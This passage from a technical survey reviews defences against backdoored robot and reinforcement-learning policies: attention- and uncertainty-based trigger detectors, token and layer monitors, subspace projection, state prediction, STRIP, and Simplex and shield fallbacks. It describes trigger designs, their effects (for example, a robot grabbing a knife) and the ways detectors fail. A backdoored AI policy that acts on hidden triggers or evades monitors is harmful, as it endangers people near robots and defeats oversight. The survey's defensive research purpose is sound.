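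Robot policies can also have triggers that look ordinary. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the position of the robot's arm at the start of the task, so the camera image contains no suspicious object. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes attacks that make a robot drift gradually off course. The tests below cover neither kind of attack.

### Finding the trigger in the image

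If a trigger occupies a small part of the image, a defender can try to find it and paint over it. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, found that a backdoored policy's early layers distribute attention in much the same way with or without a trigger. In the later layers, the trigger draws attention away from the objects needed for the task. Their defence looks for image tokens that receive a lot of attention in the later layers and lie far from the average clean token. It hides the matching patches, and a second network redraws them before the policy receives the image.

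Attention alone does not reliably identify the trigger, because the bowl that a robot is supposed to pick up attracts attention too. *TrustVLA*, which appeared in July 2026 and shares some authors with the earlier paper, adds a check: it accepts a region as the trigger only if hiding that region makes the network's internal activity look normal again.

To define "normal", *TrustVLA* computes an uncertainty for every token at every layer. It passes the token through the network's output stage, which returns one number $z_k$ for each of the $V$ entries in the model's vocabulary. The total evidence $E$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

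$$
E = \sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{z_k}, \qquad u = \frac{V}{E + 2V}.
$$

The uncertainty is close to 0.5 when there is almost no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence grows. It is only a measurement to compare with clean runs, not a calibrated probability.

In a clean scene, uncertainty varies across the image. Under the attacks studied, this variation shrank in the late layers. The proposed explanation is that a trigger raises the evidence for all image tokens together. Suppose two tokens have evidence of $V$ and $3V$, giving uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies the evidence for both by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

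The suspicion score combines five statistics, each standardised against clean runs:

- the average uncertainty and the lowest uncertainty, where low values count as suspicious
- the highest evidence and the average evidence in late layers, where high values count as suspicious
- the spread of uncertainty across image tokens in the first layer, where a wide spread counts as suspicious.

None of these directly measures the shrinking differences in late layers that motivated the method. The detector probably responds more to the overall rise in evidence.

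At each query, the filter then works as follows.

1. Compute the score. If it is no higher than a threshold set on clean runs, pass the image to the policy unchanged.
2. Otherwise, find the eight image tokens whose share of attention rises most in the late layers, and build small candidate regions from them. A region may cover at most 16 of the 256 image tokens, or about 6% of the image.
3. Hide each region in turn and compute the score again. Reject the region if the score stays above the threshold.
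4. From the remaining regions, choose one that lowers the score a lot for its size. Fill it in to match its surroundings and give the repaired image to the policy.
5. If no region passes, report a fault and switch to a fail-safe mode, such as a halt.

For example, suppose the threshold is 4 and an image scores 9. Hiding the bowl lowers the score to 8, and hiding a coloured patch lowers it to 2. The filter paints over the patch and not the bowl, even if the bowl receives more attention.

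The main tests used OpenVLA on the four LIBERO suites, with 500 clean and 500 triggered runs per suite. Attack success is the share of the policy's clean success rate that the trigger removes. *TrustVLA* reduced the average attack success of *BadVLA* from 100% without a defence to 7.0%.

| LIBERO suite | Clean success, no defence | Clean success, defended | Triggered success, defended | Remaining attack success |
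|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 90.6% | 8.5% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.6% | 9.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 9.5% |

Without the defence, no triggered run succeeded in any suite. Compressing the images or adding noise to them did not help. *TrustVLA* also lowered the attack success rate of INFUSE, a backdoor that survives later training on clean data, from 100% to 2.2%. Resetting the weights that had changed most from the original model left that rate at 60.1%.

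The detector caught 1,989 of the 2,000 triggered *BadVLA* runs and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean ones. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from the repair. When the researchers gave the filter the trigger's exact location, average success on triggered runs rose from 90.2% to 96.1%, close to the clean level. In a smaller test on LIBERO-10, failures were concentrated in two cluttered tasks: placing a mug and a pudding near a plate, and putting a book into a caddy. In scenes like these, the repair can easily disturb something the robot needs to see.

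Checking each region improved results. In a separate test with 200 runs per suite, the average success rate on triggered runs was 74.0% when regions were chosen by attention alone and 88.4% with the full method. The rule that merges neighbouring regions raised success on LIBERO-10 from 57.0% to 83.5% but lowered it on the Goal suite from 86.5% to 74.0%.

A defender needs enough clean data to set the threshold. In tests on saved measurements, calibrating with five clean samples gave a false alarm rate of 17.2%, which fell to 2.5% with 40 samples.

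The filter adds little delay unless it has to search for a trigger. On clean runs with three of the *BadVLA* policies, it added between 13 and 18 milliseconds to a query that already took about 107. On triggered runs the average delay it added rose to between 34 and 49 milliseconds, but only 5% to 8% of queries involved a search, which implies that each search takes about 0.4 seconds. That may be acceptable for a robot arm that can pause, but probably not for one moving quickly near people.

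### Modelling tokens and layers

*TMT*, from October 2026, drops the assumption that a trigger covers a small region. It combines a model of the tokens that enter the transformer with a model of how each layer changes them. The defender trains both on clean runs of the suspect policy, whose weights stay fixed.

The token model $f$ learns from clean tokens mixed with random noise. Here $X$ is the table of clean tokens for one query, $\epsilon$ is noise of the same size, and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The model receives $(1-t)X + t\epsilon$ and learns to predict $\epsilon - X$. It also receives $c$, the average token from the previous query, as a hint about what the scene should look like.

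In deployment the filter adds no noise, so $t$ is 0. The network cannot predict noise that nobody has added, and the average of the noise is zero, so its best answer is $-X$. The suspicion score is the size of its error,

$$
s_{\text{token}} = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, 0; c) \rVert^2}{Nd},
$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each. For familiar tokens the error should be close to zero. Unfamiliar ones resemble clean tokens with noise on top, which probably leads the network to subtract noise that isn't there and so to make a larger error.

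The layer model applies the idea of a surrogate to a part of the policy. Each layer is a function that turns one set of tokens, $H_\ell$, into the next, $H_{\ell+1}$. A small network $g$ learns to predict the change from clean runs:

$$
g(H_\ell, \ell) \approx \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}.
$$

The constant $\sigma_\ell$ puts all layers on a similar scale. If a trigger makes a layer do something it never does in clean runs, the prediction should be wrong. The score averages only the largest token errors, because a trigger may affect just a few tokens. An alarm from either model flags the run.

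*TMT* monitors a single layer in deployment, which it chooses after training, while the policy performs more runs of familiar tasks. When the token model flags one of these runs and the layer errors are also abnormal, the method picks the layer with the most abnormal errors and monitors only that one from then on. The published results on unfamiliar tasks all come after this step, so they assume that the detector has already caught the backdoor once on a familiar task. An attacker who first uses the trigger during a new task could face a weaker detector.

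### Detection on unseen tasks

A new task changes the images and movements even without an attack, so *TMT* trained each detector on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other seven, using a variant of OpenVLA. The table shows the share of triggered runs that each detector caught, with the share of clean runs it flagged in brackets. ReDiffuser and FIPER are methods for detecting when a robot's behaviour is unfamiliar or likely to fail, which *TMT* adapted to detect triggered runs.

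| Detector | *BadVLA* | GoBA | *DropVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TMT* | 100% (0.57%) | 83.43% (8.57%) | 73.6% (0%) |
| *TrustVLA* | 100% (0.57%) | 18% (50.86%) | 0.4% (0.4%) |
| ReDiffuser | 100% (4%) | 15.14% (0.29%) | 22.8% (0%) |
| FIPER | 0% (1.71%) | 5.14% (1.14%) | 26% (0%) |

The way each attack changes the policy explains much of this pattern. *BadVLA* trains the network to represent triggered images very differently from clean ones, which creates the internal disturbance that a monitor looks for. *TMT* and *TrustVLA* both raised the alarm at the query where the trigger appeared. Under *GoBA*, the robot still reaches, grasps and places competently, in a sequence that resembles a clean run. *DropVLA* changes one number in the action, the gripper command, and leaves the rest of the task alone.

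A second experiment largely rules out the unfamiliar tasks as the explanation for *TrustVLA*'s low scores. When the detectors had clean runs from every task, *TrustVLA* still caught only 18.6% of GoBA runs and 10% of *DropVLA* runs, and it flagged about 22% of clean runs in each case. Its five statistics came from a study of *BadVLA* and INFUSE, and they seem not to carry over to attacks that disturb the network less. The GoBA result is more serious because *TrustVLA* is meant to handle physical objects as triggers. The *DropVLA* trigger in this test combined a red dot with the word "carefully" in the instruction, and *TrustVLA* does not claim to cover triggers in text.

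FIPER's main weakness was unfamiliar tasks. It caught every triggered *DropVLA* run on familiar tasks, with false alarms on 6.88% of clean runs, but caught only 26% of triggered runs on new tasks. The performance of *TMT* dropped less on new tasks. On familiar tasks, it caught 100%, 95.4% and 100% of triggered runs for the three attacks and flagged at most 1.6% of clean runs.

The two parts of *TMT* responded very differently to new tasks. The token model alone caught 95.4% of GoBA runs on familiar tasks but only 0.57% on new ones, while the layer model's detection rate fell from 88.8% to 83.43%. New objects and instructions change the tokens that enter the network, but the layers may process them in much the same way. On new tasks the token model alone still caught every *BadVLA* run, but only 15.2% of *DropVLA* runs. Detecting GoBA and *DropVLA* on new tasks therefore depended almost entirely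 on the layer model. For GoBA, the token model added only false alarms, raising their rate from 7.43% to 8.57%. This makes the earlier choice of layer even more important for these two attacks, since the token model would rarely raise the first alarm if the trigger appeared on a new task.

Setting the threshold is harder than ranking the runs. On *DropVLA*, *TMT* had an AUROC of 1.000 but missed more than a quarter of the triggered runs. Nearly every triggered run scored higher than nearly every clean one, so a lower threshold would have caught most of the runs it missed, but a defender who has only clean runs from three tasks could not know this. FIPER had an AUROC of 0.955 on the same attack and caught only 26% of the triggered runs.

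Detection speed also differed between attacks. For GoBA, the alarm came 0.28 queries after the trigger on average, when the robot would usually have only begun to move towards the wrong object. For *DropVLA*, it came after 5.68 queries, counting only the runs that *TMT* caught. Xu and colleagues used eight actions per query, so about 45 actions would run before the alarm. By then the robot has probably dropped the object, which matters if it was holding a knife or a glass. As a more direct safeguard, Xu and colleagues recommend a quick check of the robot's state or grip force before the gripper may open. This check needs no access to the network and could work alongside an internal monitor.

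These comparisons call for some caution because *TMT* uses its own adaptations of the rival methods. It also describes the comparison as post hoc, so the results may have influenced some choices about the method or the tests. Its adaptation of *TrustVLA* reproduced the original's near-perfect detection of *BadVLA*, which suggests that the adaptation works. The adaptation's results on GoBA and *DropVLA* can't be checked against the original tests, which covered neither attack.

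*TMT*'s lead also shrank on other policies. Against GoBA on the π0.5 policy, it caught 87.67% of triggered runs on new tasks with no false alarms, while FIPER caught 86.67% with false alarms on 8% of clean runs. On VLA-Adapter, a smaller policy, *TMT* caught 83.33% and ReDiffuser 79.67%, both with few false alarms. But no rival did well on all three policies, and a defender cannot know in advance which rival will suit a particular robot.

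### Tests on physical robots

Both methods have also run on real robot arms, in small experiments with π0.5. *TMT* used the GoBA attack and four pick-and-place tasks, two to train the detector and two to test it, with 30 runs per test task. The detector caught every triggered run and flagged no clean ones. In one demonstration of the attack, the robot was supposed to put a carrot in a pot, but it picked up a knife when the trigger, an aubergine, was on the table.

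RND, a general novelty detector from 2018, did the same. In the simulated GoBA test on new tasks, RND caught 0.57% of triggered runs and flagged 37.43% of clean ones, so triggered and clean runs were probably much easier to tell apart in the real tasks. Sixty clean runs are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were nearly 5%, a detector would have a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarms in that many runs.

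*TrustVLA*'s physical test measured whether the robot could still finish its task. The attack was *BadVLA*, with a purple wooden block as the trigger.

| Task (30 runs each) | Clean policy | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Trigger and *TrustVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 26 | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Put one block on a plate, stack another | 30 | 28 | 1 | 24 |

The filter restored most of the performance lost to the trigger, with recovery ratios of 88% and 85%. With 30 runs the uncertainty is large, and the 95% confidence interval for 24 successes is about 63% to 90%. The backdoor was also less well hidden than in simulation. Even without the trigger, it reduced successful runs on the strawberry task from 26 to 17, which a buyer might notice if they knew how well a clean policy performs.

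### Retraining the policy after an alarm

*TMT* also tests removing the backdoor through self-distillation, which trains a copy of the suspect policy to ignore the trigger. The frozen original controls the robot in a clean scene, and the same actions are applied in a second scene that contains the trigger. The copy learns from the matching observations from the two scenes. This is retraining rather than filtering, because it replaces the policy's weights.

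Success on triggered LIBERO-10 runs rose from 0% to 92.2% for BadVLA, from 0.4% to 94.8% for GoBA and from 0% to 95.5% for DropVLA. Success on clean runs changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The method needs the trigger but no clean reference policy. A runtime alarm could help by recording the scene in which the backdoor became active. Building matching scenes with and without the trigger is easy in a simulator but much harder on a physical robot, where two runs with identical commands rarely turn out exactly alike.

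## Cleaning the observation before the agent acts

When a trigger is only in the agent's observations, a defender can try to remove it from them and let the agent's own policy choose the action. *TrustVLA* does this for camera images by painting over a suspicious region. Two older methods don't need to locate the trigger. One keeps only the patterns that occur in clean episodes, and the other predicts what the agent should be observing.

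### Projection onto the clean subspace

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these methods and proved a guarantee for it. The paper treats an observation as a vector $s$ of $D$ numbers, such as pixel values. The attacker adds a trigger $f$, which may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. The policy then receives $s + f$, while the true state of the environment stays the same.

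The defence has four steps.

1. Run the policy in $n$ clean episodes and take one state from each, so that the samples are independent.
2. Subtract the average state and compute the covariance matrix, which records how the $D$ numbers vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the clean states vary along them. Keep the first $d$, called $\hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_d$, which span the "safe subspace".
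4. In deployment, replace every observation with its projection onto that subspace, and give the result to the policy:

$$
\hat s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \hat u_i \hat u_i^{\top}(s + f)
$$

The average is added back afterwards. There is no alarm or threshold, because every observation goes through the projection.

A small example shows what the projection can and cannot remove. Suppose a radio controller receives two standardised measurements, signal quality and bitrate, which range from −2 to 2 and are always equal in clean operation. Clean states therefore vary only along the direction (1, 1), and the projection replaces both measurements with their average. In the example, the true state is (1, 1), and an attacker tries three triggers.

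| Trigger | Observation with trigger | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (5, 5) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| (0, −4) | (1, −3) | (−1, −1) |

The first trigger pushes the measurements apart, which never happens in clean operation, and the projection removes it completely. The second raises both measurements together. Clean measurements also vary in this direction, so the projection leaves the trigger in place, even though no clean state has values near 6. The third changes only the bitrate. The projection removes part of it, but the policy still acts on the wrong state.

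A range check would catch the second trigger here, but it would miss a trigger that combines ordinary values in an unusual way. The missing Breakout tile that Vyas and colleagues used to defeat this defence is one such trigger. Tiles disappear in normal play, so the safe subspace contains patterns of missing tiles, along with every weighted sum of those patterns. Vyas and colleagues tried subspaces of up to 28,000 dimensions, and none neutralised the trigger.

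### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the backdoored policy is optimal on clean states and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. It also needs three further assumptions:

- Clean states stay within a fixed distance of the safe subspace, and very large values are rare (the distribution is sub-Gaussian, with a constant $K$).
- The policy is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving the observation by a distance $x$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Lx$ in total.
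- The trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, and the average length of a triggered observation is at most $B$.

Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$ be the true variances of clean states along the eigenvectors. Let $V^*$ be the best possible discounted return and $V_{\text{defended}}$ the return of the defended policy under attack. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$
V^* - V_{\text{defended}} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\lambda_{d+1} + \dots + \lambda_D} + \varepsilon,
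$$

provided that the number of clean samples satisfies

$$
n \ge \frac{C\,d\,B^2L^2K^4\lambda_1^2}{(\lambda_d - \lambda_{d+1})^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\left(D + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right),
$$

where $C$ is a constant.

The first term in the bound is the loss from discarding real information, and more samples do not reduce it. The second, $\varepsilon$, comes from estimating the subspace with limited data, and halving it takes four times as many samples. The trigger adds no term because, under the third assumption, an exact projection removes the trigger. Estimating the subspace also takes more samples when the variance drops only slightly after direction $d$, since the boundary of the subspace is then hard to find.

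The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100, but the bound multiplies the square root by $10{,}000L$. It is therefore informative only if $L$ times the square root is below 0.01. The required number of samples is also multiplied by $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is 100 million.

Far fewer samples were enough in the 2022 experiments. In a version of the Atari game Boxing, the agent observed 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger set to 255 a byte that is always zero in clean play. The triggered agent walked up to its opponent and let itself be beaten. In Breakout, a 6 × 6 square made the agent stop moving. Projection restored the clean score with at most 24 samples in Boxing and fewer than 37,000 in Breakout.

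The number of directions to keep was harder to choose. Bharti and colleagues looked for the point where the variance suddenly drops, and kept 24 of 32 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 of 28,224 in Breakout. Scores fell when they kept fewer, because the policy lost useful information, and when they kept more, because the trigger was no longer fully removed.

Projection is also slow for images. With these Breakout settings, each step takes about 1.1 billion multiplications. In Atari tests by Yu and colleagues, 1,000 episodes took 14 minutes without a defence and 77 minutes with projection, after nearly an hour to prepare the subspace. The method suits short lists of measurements better. The mobile network controller of Uddin and colleagues has 160 inputs and projection keeps 20 directions, so each step takes only 6,400 multiplications. Papers also disagree about how much of its score the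 agent keeps under projection.

### A newer test on network data

In 2026, Uddin and colleagues tested projection on this controller against four attacks: TrojDRL; Q-Incept; SleeperNets, which alters the rewards of stored episodes; and BadRL, which poisons only the steps where a wrong action matters most. In the first test, they built each trigger to lie entirely in the discarded directions. Projection restored all of the lost return, but that design made this result almost certain.

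In the second test, the triggers imitated real network trouble, with a lower bitrate and more transmission errors. The table shows the fraction of each trigger that lay outside the safe subspace, which is the length of the discarded part divided by the trigger's full length. By this measure, the third trigger in the two-number example is 71% outside. The last two columns give recovery ratios.

| Attack | Share outside the safe subspace | Projection | Autoencoder |
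|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| *TrojDRL* | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

Projection failed against three of the four attacks. The accompanying alarm, which measures the distance between an observation and its projection, did little better on those three, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62. *TrojDRL*'s triggered observations tended to be closer to the safe subspace than clean ones. A small neural network could tell triggered from clean observations perfectly, but training it requires labelled examples of the trigger, which a defender would not normally have.

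The autoencoder is more practical because it learns only from clean data. It is a neural network that compresses each observation to 24 numbers and rebuilds it. Unlike projection, it can learn curved patterns, such as one measurement levelling off as another rises. If a triggered observation doesn't fit these patterns, the rebuilt version looks more normal.

These recovery figures probably overstate how well the autoencoder would work elsewhere. Maintaining service quality is the right action in every state of this simplified task, so any ordinary-looking reconstruction is good enough, even if it misrepresents the state of the network. Projection achieved full recovery in the first test with a subspace estimated from only eight clean states, which can vary in at most seven directions around their average. In contrast, a Breakout agent needs the ball's exact position, so a plausible screen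 with the ball in the wrong place would not help it.

Projection can also fail if the calibration data is contaminated. When 10% of the calibration data contained triggers, recovery from the second version of BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger had become part of the safe subspace. Projection still removed triggers built to lie outside the clean subspace.

### Predicting the next clean state

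The second method uses the fact that each state follows from the one before. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, train a surrogate model $T$ of the environment to predict the next state from the previous state and action. If the observation $s_t$ is too far from the prediction, the agent acts on the prediction instead:

$$
\hat s_t = T(x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if } \lVert s_t - \hat s_t\rVert \le H, \\ \hat s_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
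$$

Here $x_t$ is the state the agent acts on and $H$ is the threshold. Lin and colleagues had already used predicted game frames in a similar way, but their detector compares the policy's actions on the real and predicted frames. Chen and colleagues also suggest comparing actions for images, where a small trigger may hardly change the distance between frames.

A prediction can be close to the true state and still lead the policy to a very different action. Chen and colleagues therefore train the model to match both the next state and the action that the policy took there, by minimising

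$$
\lVert s_t - T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\rVert + \lVert a_t - \pi(T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}))\rVert.
$$

For one agent, adding the second term increased the average error in the predicted state from 0.17 to 0.31 but reduced the error in the action from 0.35 to 0.08. Training with this term normally requires access to the policy's weights, because the training signal has to pass through the policy. The basic model needs only recorded states and actions.

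The tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a model trained on 50,000 recorded steps. In every 20 steps, the trigger appeared for either one step or two steps in a row. The table gives the average scores of two backdoored agents, saved after 500,000 and 800,000 training steps.

| Condition | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,523 | 2,994 |
| One-step trigger, no defence | 1,247 | 998 |
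| One-step trigger, model trained on states only | 1,526 | 2,214 |
| One-step trigger, model trained on states and actions | 1,516 | 3,113 |
| Two-step trigger, no defence | 112 | 64 |
| Two-step trigger, model trained on states only | 113 | 679 |
| Two-step trigger, model trained on states and actions | 1,341 | 3,085 |

Both models worked fairly well against one-step triggers. Against two-step triggers, the model trained only on states gave almost no protection. The other model restored 87% of the earlier agent's lost score and all of the later agent's.

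The second triggered step is harder because the model no longer starts from a true state. It has to predict from its own previous prediction, and the errors accumulate. If each prediction adds an error of at most $e$, and existing errors grow by at most a factor $M$ per step, the error after $m$ triggered steps is at most

$$
e\,(1 + M + M^2 + \dots + M^{m-1}).
$$

With $e = 0.4$ and $M = 1.2$, the limit is 0.88 after two steps and 5.2 after seven. If the threshold $H$ is 4, the true observation after seven steps may be so far from the prediction that the filter rejects it and continues from the wrong state, even if the trigger has disappeared.

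The published tests do not cover long-lasting triggers, since every trigger lasted two steps and was followed by 18 clean ones. Kiourti and colleagues kept their patch on the screen for almost the whole game, and a prediction model's output would probably drift from the true state long before the end. *PolicyGuard*, *BehaviorGuard* and *ORAN-DEFEND* do not compare against this method, so the 2023 results remain the main evidence for it.

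A defender should also train the prediction model rather than download one. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in world models, which are learned simulators of this kind. They then trained new controllers inside them using only clean data. A simulated walking robot trained this way earned a return of 961 without the trigger and 42 with it.

### Blending observations with STRIP

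*STRIP*, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed for image classifiers, alters the observation to detect a trigger rather than remove it. It superimposes other images on the incoming one and checks how much the predicted class changes. Predictions for a normal image should vary with the image added, but if a trigger controls the output, the prediction may stay the same as long as the trigger is visible. STRIP measures this variation by entropy, which is low when most predictions agree.

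Suppose a Breakout agent receives eight blended versions of one screen. If it chooses left three times, right three times and no movement twice, the entropy of its actions is 1.56 bits. If it chooses no movement seven times and left once, the entropy is only 0.54 bits, which suggests a trigger.

Continuous actions need a different measure of agreement. Riaño and colleagues blend the observation equally with each of eight clean frames and score the resulting actions by their average cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when they all point in the same direction. In their tests on a planner with a backdoored world model, this score had an AUROC of 1.00 for a patch trigger but only 0.72 for an additive trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Blending halves the strength of both triggers, and the faint one may become too weak to control the action.

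The same effect may explain why STRIP did no better than chance on the coded backdoors in Guo and Huang's tests. A program that checks for an exact patch will not detect a half-transparent copy, so the agent behaves normally on every blended screen.

STRIP also assumes that different observations usually call for different actions. That is reasonable for a classifier with many classes, but a LavaWorld agent moves forward in many situations, so its actions may agree even without a trigger. Untargeted backdoors cause the opposite problem, because random actions raise the entropy and make a triggered observation look normal. If the policy has a memory, the defender also has to restore the same memory before testing each blended observation.

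When STRIP raises an alarm, it does not give the agent a safe action. A classifier can refuse to label a suspicious image, but an agent still has to act at that step. Riaño and colleagues point out that detecting a trigger in a control loop does not restore correct behaviour. STRIP therefore has to be combined with a replacement action or a way of cleaning the observation.

### Comparison with action filters

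Projection and state prediction need no replacement action because the policy still chooses what to do. The agent therefore keeps its skill in situations that a list of reference actions or an imperfect copy might handle badly.

Projection also works from the first triggered step, which matters when one mistake has lasting consequences. In an example by Bharti and colleagues, the agent gets an immediate reward of 1 for a single triggered action but loses a reward of 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its return is 1 instead of 99. *BehaviorGuard*'s five-step gate would let this action through.

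Projection changes every observation, including clean ones, so the agent loses any useful detail outside the safe subspace. State prediction changes only the observations it flags, but it needs a threshold and can raise false alarms. An action filter leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged until it intervenes.

Cleaning the observation does not help against a trigger such as an opponent standing still, because the observation is already accurate. A projection that removed the unusual posture would misrepresent the opponent to the agent. An action filter can still reject the agent's harmful response.

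## Choosing the replacement action

An action filter that rejects an action has to supply another one. Doing nothing is rarely neutral. A walking robot, for example, falls over if it stops sending joint commands. Runtime assurance systems monitor an untrusted controller and switch to a trusted one when necessary. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey covering learned environment models in control, notes that this requires a backup and a rule for switching to it, not just an alarm. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that the system must still be in a recoverable state and that the backup must be able to recover it. Calibrating the filter's false alarm rate well does not guarantee that its interventions are safe.

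A defender has five main options.

| Replacement | What the defender needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or hand over to a person | A state in which stopping is safe, or a person ready to act | Many systems cannot stop safely, and people need time to take over |
| Simple trusted controller | A verified controller and an estimate of the states it can recover from | It usually performs worse than the agent |
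| Rule-based shield | A written safety rule and a model of the environment | It blocks only what breaks the rule |
| Surrogate policy's action | Clean recordings of the agent | The copy's mistakes can build up |
| Replanning in a simulator | A simulator, a measure of harm and enough time | It needs a lot of computation for each action |

Stopping is the simplest option where it is safe. A robot arm can usually stop mid-task, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A copied policy and the reference actions in *BehaviorGuard* both imitate what the agent did in clean episodes, so the quality of those recordings limits them. A trusted controller or a shield does not depend on the agent's past behaviour.

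### A simple controller as backup

The standard design for a trusted backup is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. It has three parts: a capable controller that nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that selects which one acts.

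*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose an engineer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. The system can run the fast program, check that its output is in order, and use the slow program if the check fails or the fast one takes too long. As long as the fast program can only rearrange the items, the final output is correct whatever that program does.

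Actions are harder to check than sorted lists, because often nobody knows which action is correct. Sha's solution is to accept even a poor action if the simple controller could still recover from the state that would follow. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

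Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this design to a neural network that balances a pole on a rotating arm. The state $x$ consists of two angles and two angular speeds. The researchers estimated the region from which a simple linear controller can bring the pole back to balance:

$$
x^{\top}Px < 1
$$

The matrix $P$ sets the shape of the region. The left-hand side is an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. The network controls the pole until the index reaches 1. The linear controller then takes over until the index falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. In an experiment, the network drove the pole towards instability after a strong push, and the linear controller took over and restored the balance.

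The monitor checks only the state of the pole, so it doesn't need to recognise a trigger. It should therefore limit a backdoor in the same way as an ordinary error, although Nesti and colleagues did not test this. As a simplification, their monitor checks the current state instead of the predicted next state, so a single bad command could push the pole beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. This never happened in their experiments, but an attacker could search for such a command.

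Two designs from 2026 predict one step ahead. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the filter predicts a safety-critical quantity and overrides the learned action if the prediction crosses a threshold, which is low enough that the backup controller still has enough force to recover. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) represents the safe region with a neural network and adds a separate verification step. Its filter executes the backup action only if the proposed action would take the system out of that region.

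A purchased agent is software and might do more than choose actions. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the neural network in one virtual machine, with no direct access to the motors, and the monitor, the safe controller and the motor control in another. Sha likewise requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup and the agent need not have equivalent functions. A backup that can only bring a car to a safe stop may be sufficient. Using a second learned agent as the backup could be a mistake, because redundant learned components can share the same faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Two agents from one supplier might also share a backdoor.

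A small recovery region makes the filter restrictive, since the agent loses control whenever it leaves that region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by switching between several backup controllers and computing the safe region for the current conditions. The system kept a mobile robot safe despite injected faults. It also protected the robot against the errors of a controller trained by behaviour cloning, which suggests that a defender could run a copied policy with a simple controller as a backup.

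Another cause of needless interventions is that these filters check whether the backup could rescue the system, not whether the agent's own plan is safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods in this respect, including model predictive shielding, which simulates the agent's control for one more interval, followed by the backup manoeuvre. Suppose a train must never stop in a tunnel and its backup manoeuvre is to brake. The filter would not let the train enter, because braking a moment later would leave it inside.

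A method called gatekeeper also tries later switching times, so it would let the train enter the tunnel if the train could drive through and brake on the far side. This works well for a trustworthy controller but is riskier for a backdoored one, because the plan assumes that the agent will behave in the tunnel as it did in the simulation. A trigger inside the tunnel could make the agent stop the train there.

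### Shielding a water tank

A shield works out in advance which actions could lead to a violation of a rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a hot-water tank as an example. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy. The energy used depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, so the agent has to learn it. The safety requirements and the physical limits are known:

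- The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry.
- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second.
- Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed.
- After opening or closing, the valve must stay in that position for at least three seconds.

Suppose the tank contains 94 litres and the agent tries to open the valve. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second, nothing flows out, and the valve cannot close for three seconds. The level would reach $94 + 3 \times 2 = 100$ litres, which breaks the rule. Starting from 93 litres, it would reach only 99. The shield therefore keeps a closed valve closed whenever the level is above 93. Similarly, closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank in three seconds, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4.

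The general method treats the environment as an opponent in a game.

1. List all the states, including the water level, the valve position and the time since the valve last moved. The tank game has 602 states.
2. Mark every state that breaks a rule.
3. Mark every state from which the environment could force a move into a marked state, whatever the agent does. Repeat until there are no more states to mark.
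4. In deployment, allow an action only if it cannot lead to a marked state. Otherwise, execute an action that meets this condition.

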